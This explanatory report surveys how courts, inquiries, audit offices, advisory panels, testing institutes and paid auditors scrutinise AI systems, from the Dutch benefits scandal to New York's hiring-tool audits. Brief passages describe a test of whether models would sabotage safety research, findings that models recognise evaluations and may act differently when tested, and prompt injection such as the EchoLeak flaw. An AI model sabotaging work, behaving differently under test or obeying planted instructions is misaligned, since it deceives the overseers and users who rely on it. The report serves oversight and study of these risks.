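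| If Maria's family shows that | The judge must |
|---|---|
| The claim is plausible | Order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate |
| The maker did not disclose that evidence | Presume that the product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Presume that it was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use and caused the harm | Presume that it was defective |
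| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | Presume that the defect caused the harm |
| The case is excessively difficult to prove, for example because it is so technical, but a defect or causal link is likely | Presume the defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions and can ask the judge to keep its trade secrets confidential. But the judge can order it to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. This could be one of the directive's most useful rules for a judge without technical training, because a maker could otherwise hand over a million lines of logs without explaining them.

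The maker must disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but the directive doesn't state how long it must keep any, so it may no longer have the old version when a family sues. Many providers delete their logs within weeks. A family normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation generally lasts for ten years after the product reached the market. Judges will have to decide whether a maker that deleted the evidence before the lawsuit has failed to disclose it. If not, the family can still rely on the difficulty of proving its case, but must show that a defect is likely.

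EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from around September, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, with draft laws in twelve other countries. Austria's justice ministry published its draft only on 23 October, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). No court has yet applied the new presumptions, so nobody knows how much evidence judges will require before calling a defect likely. Researchers should eventually be able to find out from the free public database of final appeal judgments that the directive requires.

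### When the machine's output is the evidence

Courts also receive the output of AI systems as evidence, such as a program's analysis of how a crash happened. In American federal courts, an expert who testified to the same analysis would have to meet Rule 702, which requires enough facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. A lawyer who submits only the program's output might avoid that test. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to output offered without an expert.

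The rule is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two public hearings and more than 70 written comments on the draft. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was then more than three years away at the earliest. The committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. By about early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project.

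Critics of the draft, including the American Association for Justice, thought it too broad. It would also be difficult to apply, because Rule 702 works partly by letting lawyers cross-examine the expert, which they can't do with a program. A judge applying Rule 707 would probably need someone to explain how the program worked and how often it was wrong, so the party might as well call an expert from the start.

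The committee is separately considering a draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a survey in which 15 of 931 federal judges said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That low number may explain why the rulemakers feel able to wait, but it excludes fakes that no one questioned.

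### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax service wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Officials often demanded back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost their homes and savings.

From 2013 the tax service used a learned system called the risk classification model to help choose which claims its staff should check. The model learned from earlier claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score, and one of the facts it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, describes how staff received the highest-scoring claims without being told why the model had selected them. (The model was separate from SyRI,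 although people sometimes confuse the two.)

The model only selected claims for checking. Officials punished families, and a very strict reading of the law meant that a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Its judges had heard many of these families' appeals one at a time and kept reaching the same harsh result.

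In 2020 the Dutch parliament set up a committee that could summon witnesses and question them in public under oath. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the law. The government resigned in January 2021.

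One witness, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax service, had advised in writing in March 2017 that the service had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The service did not follow this advice. The committee needed no technical training to ask who had read the memo and why nobody had acted on it. Those were probably the right questions to ask first, since officials could have stopped the repayment demands without understanding how the model worked.

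The committee established much less about the model. The clearest official finding on it came in July 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority, a specialist regulator, concluded that the tax service's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. By then the service had been using the model for about seven years. In February 2024 a second, longer parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), which again blamed ministers, parliament and the courts.

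None of these inquiries measured how many parents would have avoided a false accusation if the tax service had used a better model, or none at all. Many families came under suspicion because fraud investigators suspected their childminding agency and treated all its customers as suspects, so it would be wrong to describe the affair simply as the work of an algorithm. To separate the two causes, an analyst would need the model's old versions and scores, along with a random sample of claims that the model had not selected. The inquiries did not collect this evidence, so we cannot tell how much harm the model did, and it would be wrong to conclude that it did little.

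### The Netherlands Court of Audit

A public audit office can examine a system that nobody has complained about, whereas a parliamentary inquiry usually begins after a scandal. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, published a list of questions for auditing algorithms. The questions covered who is responsible, the model and its data, privacy, the security of the surrounding IT, and ethics.

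In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. The algorithms ranged from fairly simple programs to machine learning systems, and their uses included helping to assess benefit claims and checking passport photographs. The auditors asked each organisation for evidence that it met a set of basic requirements, so an organisation that claimed to have tested for bias had to show the test.

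Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity data used passport-photo software from an outside supplier and couldn't verify for itself that the software judged photographs correctly. This resembles the fault in Bridges, but the auditors found it without a citizen having to sue.

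The nine audited algorithms were not a random sample, so the results don't show that two thirds of the Dutch government's algorithms were faulty. The audit mainly examined whether organisations had their systems under control, so a pass doesn't prove that an algorithm was accurate. But the method is practical for an audit office with few specialists, because the office can ask a police force and a passport office the same questions.

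The Court of Audit followed this with a wider survey in October 2024. Seventy government organisations reported 433 AI systems they were using or trying out. Only about 5% of these systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. An audit office can't choose the right systems to examine if it doesn't know which ones exist, so the survey may matter more than a second round of nine detailed audits would have.

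The survey relied on what the organisations reported, so it could have missed systems that they forgot or did not regard as AI. The Court of Audit also can't order an organisation to switch a system off. It reports to parliament, and the result then depends on whether ministers and members of parliament act.

### When someone has to explain the error

Judges and auditors can sometimes find technical faults as well as procedural ones. The judges in Bridges saw that the police figures omitted most of the people scanned, a mistake anyone can understand once an expert or a lawyer points it out. The next police force will probably present a better test. A court might then have to decide whether 400 volunteers were enough, or whether results from a well-lit laboratory apply to a dark street. The judges would need help from an expert who had seen the data.

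If a judge presumes that the hospital's software was defective, Maria's family can receive compensation without anyone discovering why the model underrated her stroke. This is fair to the family, who could hardly have found the cause themselves. But the hospital still has to decide whether to change the model, replace the scanner or retrain the nurses, and the presumption gives it no basis for choosing. The software's maker may even prefer to pay compensation and avoid a public investigation of the fault.

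A court or committee should decide early whether it needs to know what caused the harm. A judge can stop an unlawful practice without knowing the cause, and a committee can find out which minister ignored a warning. But if the system will remain in use, somebody has to find the fault. The court or committee should then order the provider to preserve the evidence, even if no one is available to examine it yet.

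## Which standing advisers help, and what do they need?

A court can appoint an expert for a single case, but a regulator needs ongoing help because it receives monitoring reports, update notices and change plans all year. Governments arrange this in four main ways. They hire technical staff for the regulator, convene a committee of outside experts, give the legislature its own research office, or run a testing institute that many agencies share.

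| | What the advisers can see | Whom they depend on | How it can end | Must anyone answer their advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff inside the regulator | Whatever the regulator can lawfully demand | The head of the agency | Managers cut the posts | No |
| Expert committee | Mostly what the agency shows them | The agency that appoints them | Nobody renews it, or nobody calls a meeting | Usually not |
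| Research office for the legislature | Government files, and company files less often | Legislators | Legislators stop its funding | Sometimes |
| State testing institute | Models that companies agree to share | Its ministry and the companies | Ministers close it or change its task | No |

### Technical staff inside the regulator

The advisers with the best access are usually the regulator's own staff. When a company asks the FDA to authorise a change control plan, the agency's reviewers read the confidential application and can send the company questions before they decide. A specialist unit, the Digital Health Center of Excellence, supports them on software.

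The same unit helps to write policy. In August 2026, the unit led a discussion paper inviting comments on how to test medical devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper sets no policy, according to MedTech Dive, and comments closed on 19 October. The people who wrote the questions can now draw on the responses when the next application arrives.

However, specialists in a new field are often an agency's newest employees. In February 2025 the US government dismissed many recently hired staff. The FDA lost device reviewers, including people who worked on AI, and within days asked many of them to come back. The road safety regulator NHTSA, which is investigating Waymo, lost about 4% of its staff, some of them from a small office that dealt with automated vehicles.

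In-house staff are independent of the companies but not of their own managers. If the head of an agency wants faster approvals and overrules a reviewer's doubts about a pass mark, outsiders may never learn of them.

### Outside experts on a committee

A committee lets an agency consult people it could never hire full-time, and these consultations are usually public. The FDA announced its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which covers software and other digital products, in *Advisory Committee; Digital Health Committee; Establishment* (2023). According to the FDA, the committee first met for two days in November 2024. It met again for a day in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, including how to monitor them after sale.

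The FDA's *Charter of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, filed on 24 October 2025, gives the agency control over almost everything the committee does. An FDA employee calls each meeting, approves its agenda and can adjourn it. The Commissioner chooses the members, and the charter requires only two voting members. The agency doesn't have to convene the committee every year, and the committee will end in October 2027 unless it is renewed.

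The charter estimates the yearly cost at $85,578 for members' pay, travel and other expenses, plus $105,723 for half of one employee's time. For about $191,000 a year, the FDA gets a good public discussion of a broad question, but it can't expect the members to review monitoring data for the roughly 1,450 AI devices it has authorised.

The members' expertise also limits what they can check. The FDA's *Roster of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* listed nine people in May 2026. Five are doctors, and only one, Joyce Ho of Emory University, has machine learning among her listed subjects. This mix suits decisions about what patients need from a mental health app. The FDA would probably have to bring in temporary members, which the charter allows, to judge whether a drop in accuracy is due to drift.

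The notice of the second meeting, FDA's *November 6, 2025* (2025), explains that the agency generally follows its committees' advice but doesn't have to. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of its advisory committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the committee. However, these committees mostly dealt with drugs and rarely with software.

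### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act creates a panel of experts that mainly advises the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models. Its members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and publish declarations of their interests. Rules that the Commission adopted in March 2025 allow up to 60 members.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which would give its provider extra duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and identify a contact at the provider.

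After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the provider. If these aren't enough, it may test the model through an online connection or by examining the source code, and may appoint panel members to help. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

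An alert gives the Commission a well-founded reason to investigate, but the Act doesn't oblige it to do so. To get documents from a company, the panel has to ask the Commission to request them, and the Commission can refuse. Alerts cover only general-purpose models, so a panel member who discovered that a council's benefits software was rejecting eligible applicants would have to report it some other way.

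### A research office for the legislature

Legislators need advice about laws that may last for decades, and they may not want to depend on the ministries they are supposed to oversee. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for this purpose. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided what it studied. By the 1990s it had a budget of about $22 million a year and roughly 200 staff. It produced around 750 reports and other studies.

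For a typical study, staff at the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research, recruited an outside panel that included industry, universities and interest groups, and then sent drafts to reviewers. The final report set out several options for Congress and their likely effects, without recommending one. Avoiding recommendations helped the office keep the trust of both parties, but it also meant that nobody had to accept or reject its advice.

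In 1983 OTA examined the lie detector, which raises much the same questions as a learned system that flags suspects. It found some evidence that the machine could help investigate a particular crime, but very little that it worked for screening employees. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors for screening. The law came after five years and a good deal of lobbying, so OTA wasn't solely responsible for it, but OTA had given legislators an assessment that didn't come from the people selling the tests.

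Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when a new majority wanted to cut the legislature's own costs. Critics also complained that its reports took too long, often well over a year. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The British and German parliaments still have similar offices.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, took over part of the job. It began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and formed a larger science and technology team in 2019. In 2021 it published a framework for examining AI systems in government. The framework is organised around governance, data, performance and monitoring, and includes questions for auditors to ask agencies.

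GAO has a legal right to see most federal agencies' records. When it makes a recommendation, the agency's head must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what the agency has done or plans to do. Agencies usually carry out about three quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years. But GAO's technology assessments, like OTA's, mostly offer policy options, which agencies have no duty to answer. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half. The cut didn't pass, but OTA closed because Congress did pass a cut of this kind.

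### State testing institutes

Few regulators can afford a team that builds its own tests for the most capable models. A shared institute spreads the cost. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in June 2025 and put more emphasis on standards, security and American competitiveness.

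The British institute's access lets it test models that ordinary researchers cannot obtain. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research when a laboratory used them as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage. One of the four was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

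Testing a model before release gives a regulator time to act on the result, but the company may alter the model between the test and the launch. An institute should record exactly which version it tested, and an official who relies on the result should ask whether customers received the same one.

Neither government gave its institute the power to demand a model or block a release. The institutes depend on agreements with the companies, much as outside investigators do after an incident. They have also focused mainly on the largest general-purpose models. A tribunal that wants to understand a hardship-grant system, or a hospital inspector who doubts a sepsis alert, can't normally send the system to an institute for testing.

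Even generous access to one company may not be enough, because the evidence is often spread across several firms. An adviser examining a bank's lending assistant might need test results from the model's developer, settings from the firm that adapted it, and loan outcomes from the bank.

### Birmingham and New York

Two local bodies show how much advisers' usefulness depends on what they get to see, and how often. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, and its elected commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its members, who come from outside the force, read proposals from the force's data analysts and see the same project again as it develops. The committee publishes its papers and minutes. It can advise the force to continue, change or stop a project, but the chief constable decides.

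One project that came back was a national system, led by the same force, for predicting who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. Its developers at first reported that up to 75% of its flags were right. In 2020 they found a coding error in their data preparation. After they fixed it, fewer than 20% of the flags were right, and the committee unanimously refused to support further work on the system in that form.

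The committee helped by making the developers come back. If it had met only once, seen the 75% figure and given its approval, it would have had no chance to learn that the figure was wrong. The developers found the error themselves, so the case doesn't show that the committee is good at spotting faults.

Marion Oswald, a law professor who chaired the committee, published a study of it in 2022. She concluded that ethical review helps if it is combined with clear law, proper scientific standards and a police force that accepts being held to account. Her role as chair gave her unusual access but also a stake in the committee's success. A comparison with similar forces that have no such committee would be stronger evidence.

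The committee also sees only what the force brings to it. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that a reference to a nonexistent match in an intelligence report about football supporters came from Microsoft Copilot. Nobody would normally submit an everyday search with an office tool to an ethics committee. The committee's future is also uncertain, because the British government plans to abolish police commissioners in 2028.

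New York City's attempt went much worse. In 2018 the city created a task force to recommend how it should explain its automated decision systems, check them for bias and help people they had harmed. An earlier version of the law behind the task force would have required agencies to publish their source code. The final version let agencies withhold proprietary information and didn't require anyone to follow the task force's recommendations.

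The members then struggled to find out what systems the city used. In April 2019, almost a year after the task force began, two of them, Solon Barocas and Julia Stoyanovich, complained to the city council that they still didn't have the information they needed about actual systems. Members and officials also argued over the definition, since a broad one might have included ordinary spreadsheets. The final report, in November 2019, gave general recommendations and no list of systems. *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a "shadow report" from the AI Now Institute, a research group, blamed the city for the lack of access and tried to give more specific advice.

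The mayor responded by creating the post of algorithms officer, which the next administration ended in early 2022. In 2023 state auditors found that the city still had no effective framework for governing AI. A separate city law now requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and a new task force could at least start from those reports.

New York's task force had a harder job than the Birmingham committee because it had to cover dozens of agencies at once, while the committee dealt with one police force and a small group of analysts. The task force needed an inventory on the first day, a few real systems to examine, and the right to ask follow-up questions. Better-qualified members would not have solved its problem, since several were already leading researchers in the field.

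### Could AI tools supply the missing expertise?

An inspector with no technical colleague might give a provider's dossier to a chatbot and ask whether the system is safe. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the scorers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

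The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have done so in 77%. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points for 92 pairs, so any score between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing. The best model was at the top of that range. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

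Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Models might likewise overrate a dossier that neatly answers every question on a regulator's form.

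The human figure also needs caution, because the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them and dropping less certain judgments raised agreement to 68%, and removing close calls helped raise it to 77%. This somewhat supports having experts meet and argue, as committees do, although experts who agree can still be wrong. A reader of *TASTE* on the discussion forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

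*SoundnessBench* (2026) points to a more worrying habit for an inspector. It asked 12 models whether research proposals were sound, and on average they passed 74% of the unsound ones. A stricter prompt mostly made them reject sound proposals too. With the ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older model whose weights anyone can download, accepted every proposal that experts judged sound but rejected only 5.4% of those they judged unsound. With the stricter prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones.

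Neither test used monitoring evidence, and much of the work of reading that evidence is easier to check than the work tested. An AI tool can compare a change log with the version numbers in 10,000 decision records, recalculate a standard error, or list the groups for which a provider gave no results. An official can check a sample of these answers with a spreadsheet. The tests are more relevant to questions where the official would have no simple way to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, such as whether a threshold is too loose or whether a new scanner explains a rise in errors.

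Researchers could find out which advisers help by giving AI tools and human advisers the same dossiers with planted faults. They would have to write new dossiers, because a model's training data may include accounts of the Epic sepsis study or the South Wales police statistics.

Even a tool that passed would lack a good adviser's independence. Its maker might be one of the companies under examination. A provider could run its own dossier through the same tool and rewrite it until the objections stopped, or hide instructions for the tool in a document, as in the EchoLeak flaw. The tool would also be a learned system, so its answers might change after an update.

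### How to keep advisers independent and make their advice count

The people who understand a new system best have often worked for the company that makes it. The FDA's charter is meant to let the agency use their knowledge without giving them control. It bars current employees of regulated companies from membership unless a statute requires an industry representative, and these representatives can't vote. The FDA's *Industry Representative Pool for the Interests of the Medical Device Industry* lists people the agency can choose from to suit a meeting's topic. Before a meeting on a particular matter, officials check every member for conflicts of interest, which may include investments, consulting, grants, patents and paid work as an expert witness.

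These checks work less well for jobs that advisers hope to get later. A waiting period before advisers can join a company they have assessed would help, but it would also deter some of the few people qualified to advise. Testing institutes have a different weakness, because a company that dislikes a harsh report can give them less access to its next model. A legal right to test models would remove that threat.

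Researchers funded by industry don't always give advice that favors it. Microsoft supported the research by Reed and colleagues, but they argue that regulation should reach the companies that develop and adapt AI models, which include Microsoft. They disclose the funding, so readers can compare their recommendations with their funder's interests.

Staff turnover does the most damage where there is only one specialist. If each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a regulator with one has a 20% chance of losing all its expertise. For a shared team of five, the chance that all of them leave is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, if their departures are independent. They may not be, as the American dismissals of 2025 showed. Better pay helps, and so does requiring advisers to record what they tested and why they were satisfied, so that a successor can continue their work. Committees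 can also stagger their members' terms. On the FDA's roster, five of the nine terms were due to end by July 2027, including the term of the only member with listed expertise in machine learning.

The usual remedy for ignored advice is to require a reply. GAO's arrangement is a good model because it sets a deadline, names the person who must reply and sends the reply to someone who can object. EU legislators could similarly require the Commission to publish its reasons when it decides not to investigate an alert from the scientific panel, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A police force could adopt a similar rule for advice from its ethics committee.

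GAO's success rate may have causes other than the agencies' duty to reply. GAO can also return years later to check, and it may tend to recommend things that agencies are able to do. Officials can satisfy a duty to reply with a few bland sentences. But a published refusal would be useful to a court or a parliamentary committee after an accident. The Dutch inquiry into childcare benefits had to find out that the tax service had received Sandra Palmen's memo and not acted on it. If the service had been required to answer her within 180 days and send parliament a copy, somebody might have asked about the memo in 2017.

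## Can paid outside auditors do the technical work?

A regulator with one machine learning specialist, or none, can't test every system it oversees. It can require providers to hire an outside auditor, as large companies already do for their accounts. In an audit, someone outside the responsible team examines a system or its maker against stated criteria. Auditors can measure error rates, search for hidden faults and check whether a company follows its own rules. How far an official can rely on their conclusions depends mainly on what the company let them see and what has changed since the audit.

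### What can the auditor see?

Suppose a council hires an auditor to examine the software that decides its hardship grants. If the auditor has access only to outputs, they can submit test applications and record the decisions. They can then measure errors, compare groups of applicants, and check whether two people who differ only in age get the same answer. But the results cover only the kinds of cases tested, and the test can miss rare errors. Even if 3,000 test cases produce no dangerous error, a system that decides a million cases a year could still make 1,000 such errors in that time.

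General-purpose models create a further problem because they may behave differently if they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test conversations from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. Models have improved a great deal since then. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but an auditor who sees only its outputs can't easily rule out that it does.

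An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for faults more efficiently. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an application would move its score most. If a chatbot refuses to give dangerous instructions, the auditor can retrain a copy to find out whether it could still produce them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need this access, along with the developer's documents and test results. Even then, finding no faults does not prove that there are none.

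An auditor can also examine an organisation's procedures by reading its policies, interviewing staff and tracing what happened after an alarm. This can show whether the organisation does what it promised, but it may deceive the auditor. PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

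| What the auditor examines | What this can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the system is wrong on the cases tested, and for whom | Why it is wrong, or how it behaves in untested conditions |
| The model's internals | A more thorough search for hidden faults and abilities | How staff use the system, or a guarantee that no fault remains |
| The organisation's procedures | Whether the company follows its own rules and responds to warnings | Whether the system's answers are right |

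An overseer should therefore decide which claim to check before deciding what access to demand. An auditor may need only a hiring tool's outputs and good records of the applicants to find out whether the tool favours men, but must examine the company's procedures to find out whether the company would notice a decline in accuracy.

Even with full access, outside auditors can't get reliable results from a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it warns that researchers still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they're meant to.

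### When does an audit go out of date?

An audit, like an approval, is evidence about only one version of a system. If Cursor released a new Composer model every five hours, a yearly audit would cover about one version in 1,750. An auditor of such a product would do better to examine the checks every release must pass, and then test a few releases chosen at random.

A fixed renewal date, like an expiry date for approvals, can miss sudden changes. An overseer should therefore also name the events that require a new audit:

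- an update that moves the results for any important group by more than an agreed amount
- a new use for the system, or a new population
- new equipment or a new source of data
- a change in the law that alters the right answer
- an incident that the audited controls should have prevented
- the discovery of an attack or a dangerous ability that the auditor didn't test for.

The last of these can undermine an audit even if the system and its users haven't changed. After the discovery of EchoLeak, for example, an earlier audit that hadn't tested Microsoft's assistant for hidden instructions in emails would no longer have been good evidence that the assistant was secure.

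The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, would make auditors partly responsible for withdrawing outdated findings. If new information, new abilities or a change to the model convinced an auditor that an important earlier finding was "no longer valid", the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. The developer would then have seven days to respond. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the auditor hears about the change, so the draft also requires developers to give auditors continuing access.

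Most of these events don't require a full audit. After a hospital replaces its scanners, for example, an auditor could rerun the accuracy tests on new images and leave the review of staff training until the next full audit.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of making companies buy audits. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

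The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for a group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might be breaking other laws.

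The audit also does not have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would look good, with ratios close to 1. The law requires results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so the summary could look excellent even if the tool rejected everyone over 50.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

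Only 18 of the 391 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers assess this themselves. The 18 that posted audits would be 60% of the employers using covered tools if there were 30 such employers, but 6% if there were 300. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

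The high ratios are also hard to interpret. The tools may have treated groups similarly, or employers with bad results may have stopped using their tools, or withheld those results and relied on the law's narrow definition.

A review by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 gives stronger evidence that the city missed violations. The responsible city department had relied mostly on complaints and received only two in about two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

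The 17 cases are only potential violations, and the 32 companies may not be typical. But both reviews covered the same companies, so the number of employers using these tools can't explain why one review found one case and the other found 17. The city could learn much more by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool the law covers. An inspector could then investigate a false statement.

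Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and reported in *Auditing Work* that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. They also reported that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

### The White House Accord

The US government has asked the largest AI companies to hire auditors but hasn't required it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of protection:

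- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January.

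The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards for the controls those auditors will assess. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline before its auditor has tested anything, and its board committee could meet in January with no audit findings to discuss.

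### Licensing the auditors

The June draft bill would replace promises with legal duties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, would license "independent verification organizations", and the largest developers would have to hire one. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval.

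| | White House Accord | June 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to be audited | The six companies that signed | Developers of the most powerful models with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Who can be an auditor | The accord sets no qualifications | Organisations with a government licence |
| When | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for a report | Within a year of the bill becoming law, then every six months |
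| Access | No legal right | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as the audit reasonably requires |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Who selects the auditor | The company | The company, from the licensed organisations |

Under the draft, an auditor would also have to report any important limits on the scope of the work or on access. An official could then see whether an auditor who reached a favourable conclusion had examined the model for a week or only read its documentation for an afternoon.

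Licensing doesn't remove the government's need for expertise. Someone at the Center would have to decide whether an applicant's tests were good enough, and revoke the licence if new technology made those tests obsolete. The draft would let the Center consult expert panels and charge licence fees. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argued in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the measures would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

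The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, has since overtaken the draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a separate bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The Act would impose different duties on developers of different sizes, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

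*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three rival proposals that existed by early December. A revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Congress's term is about to end, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

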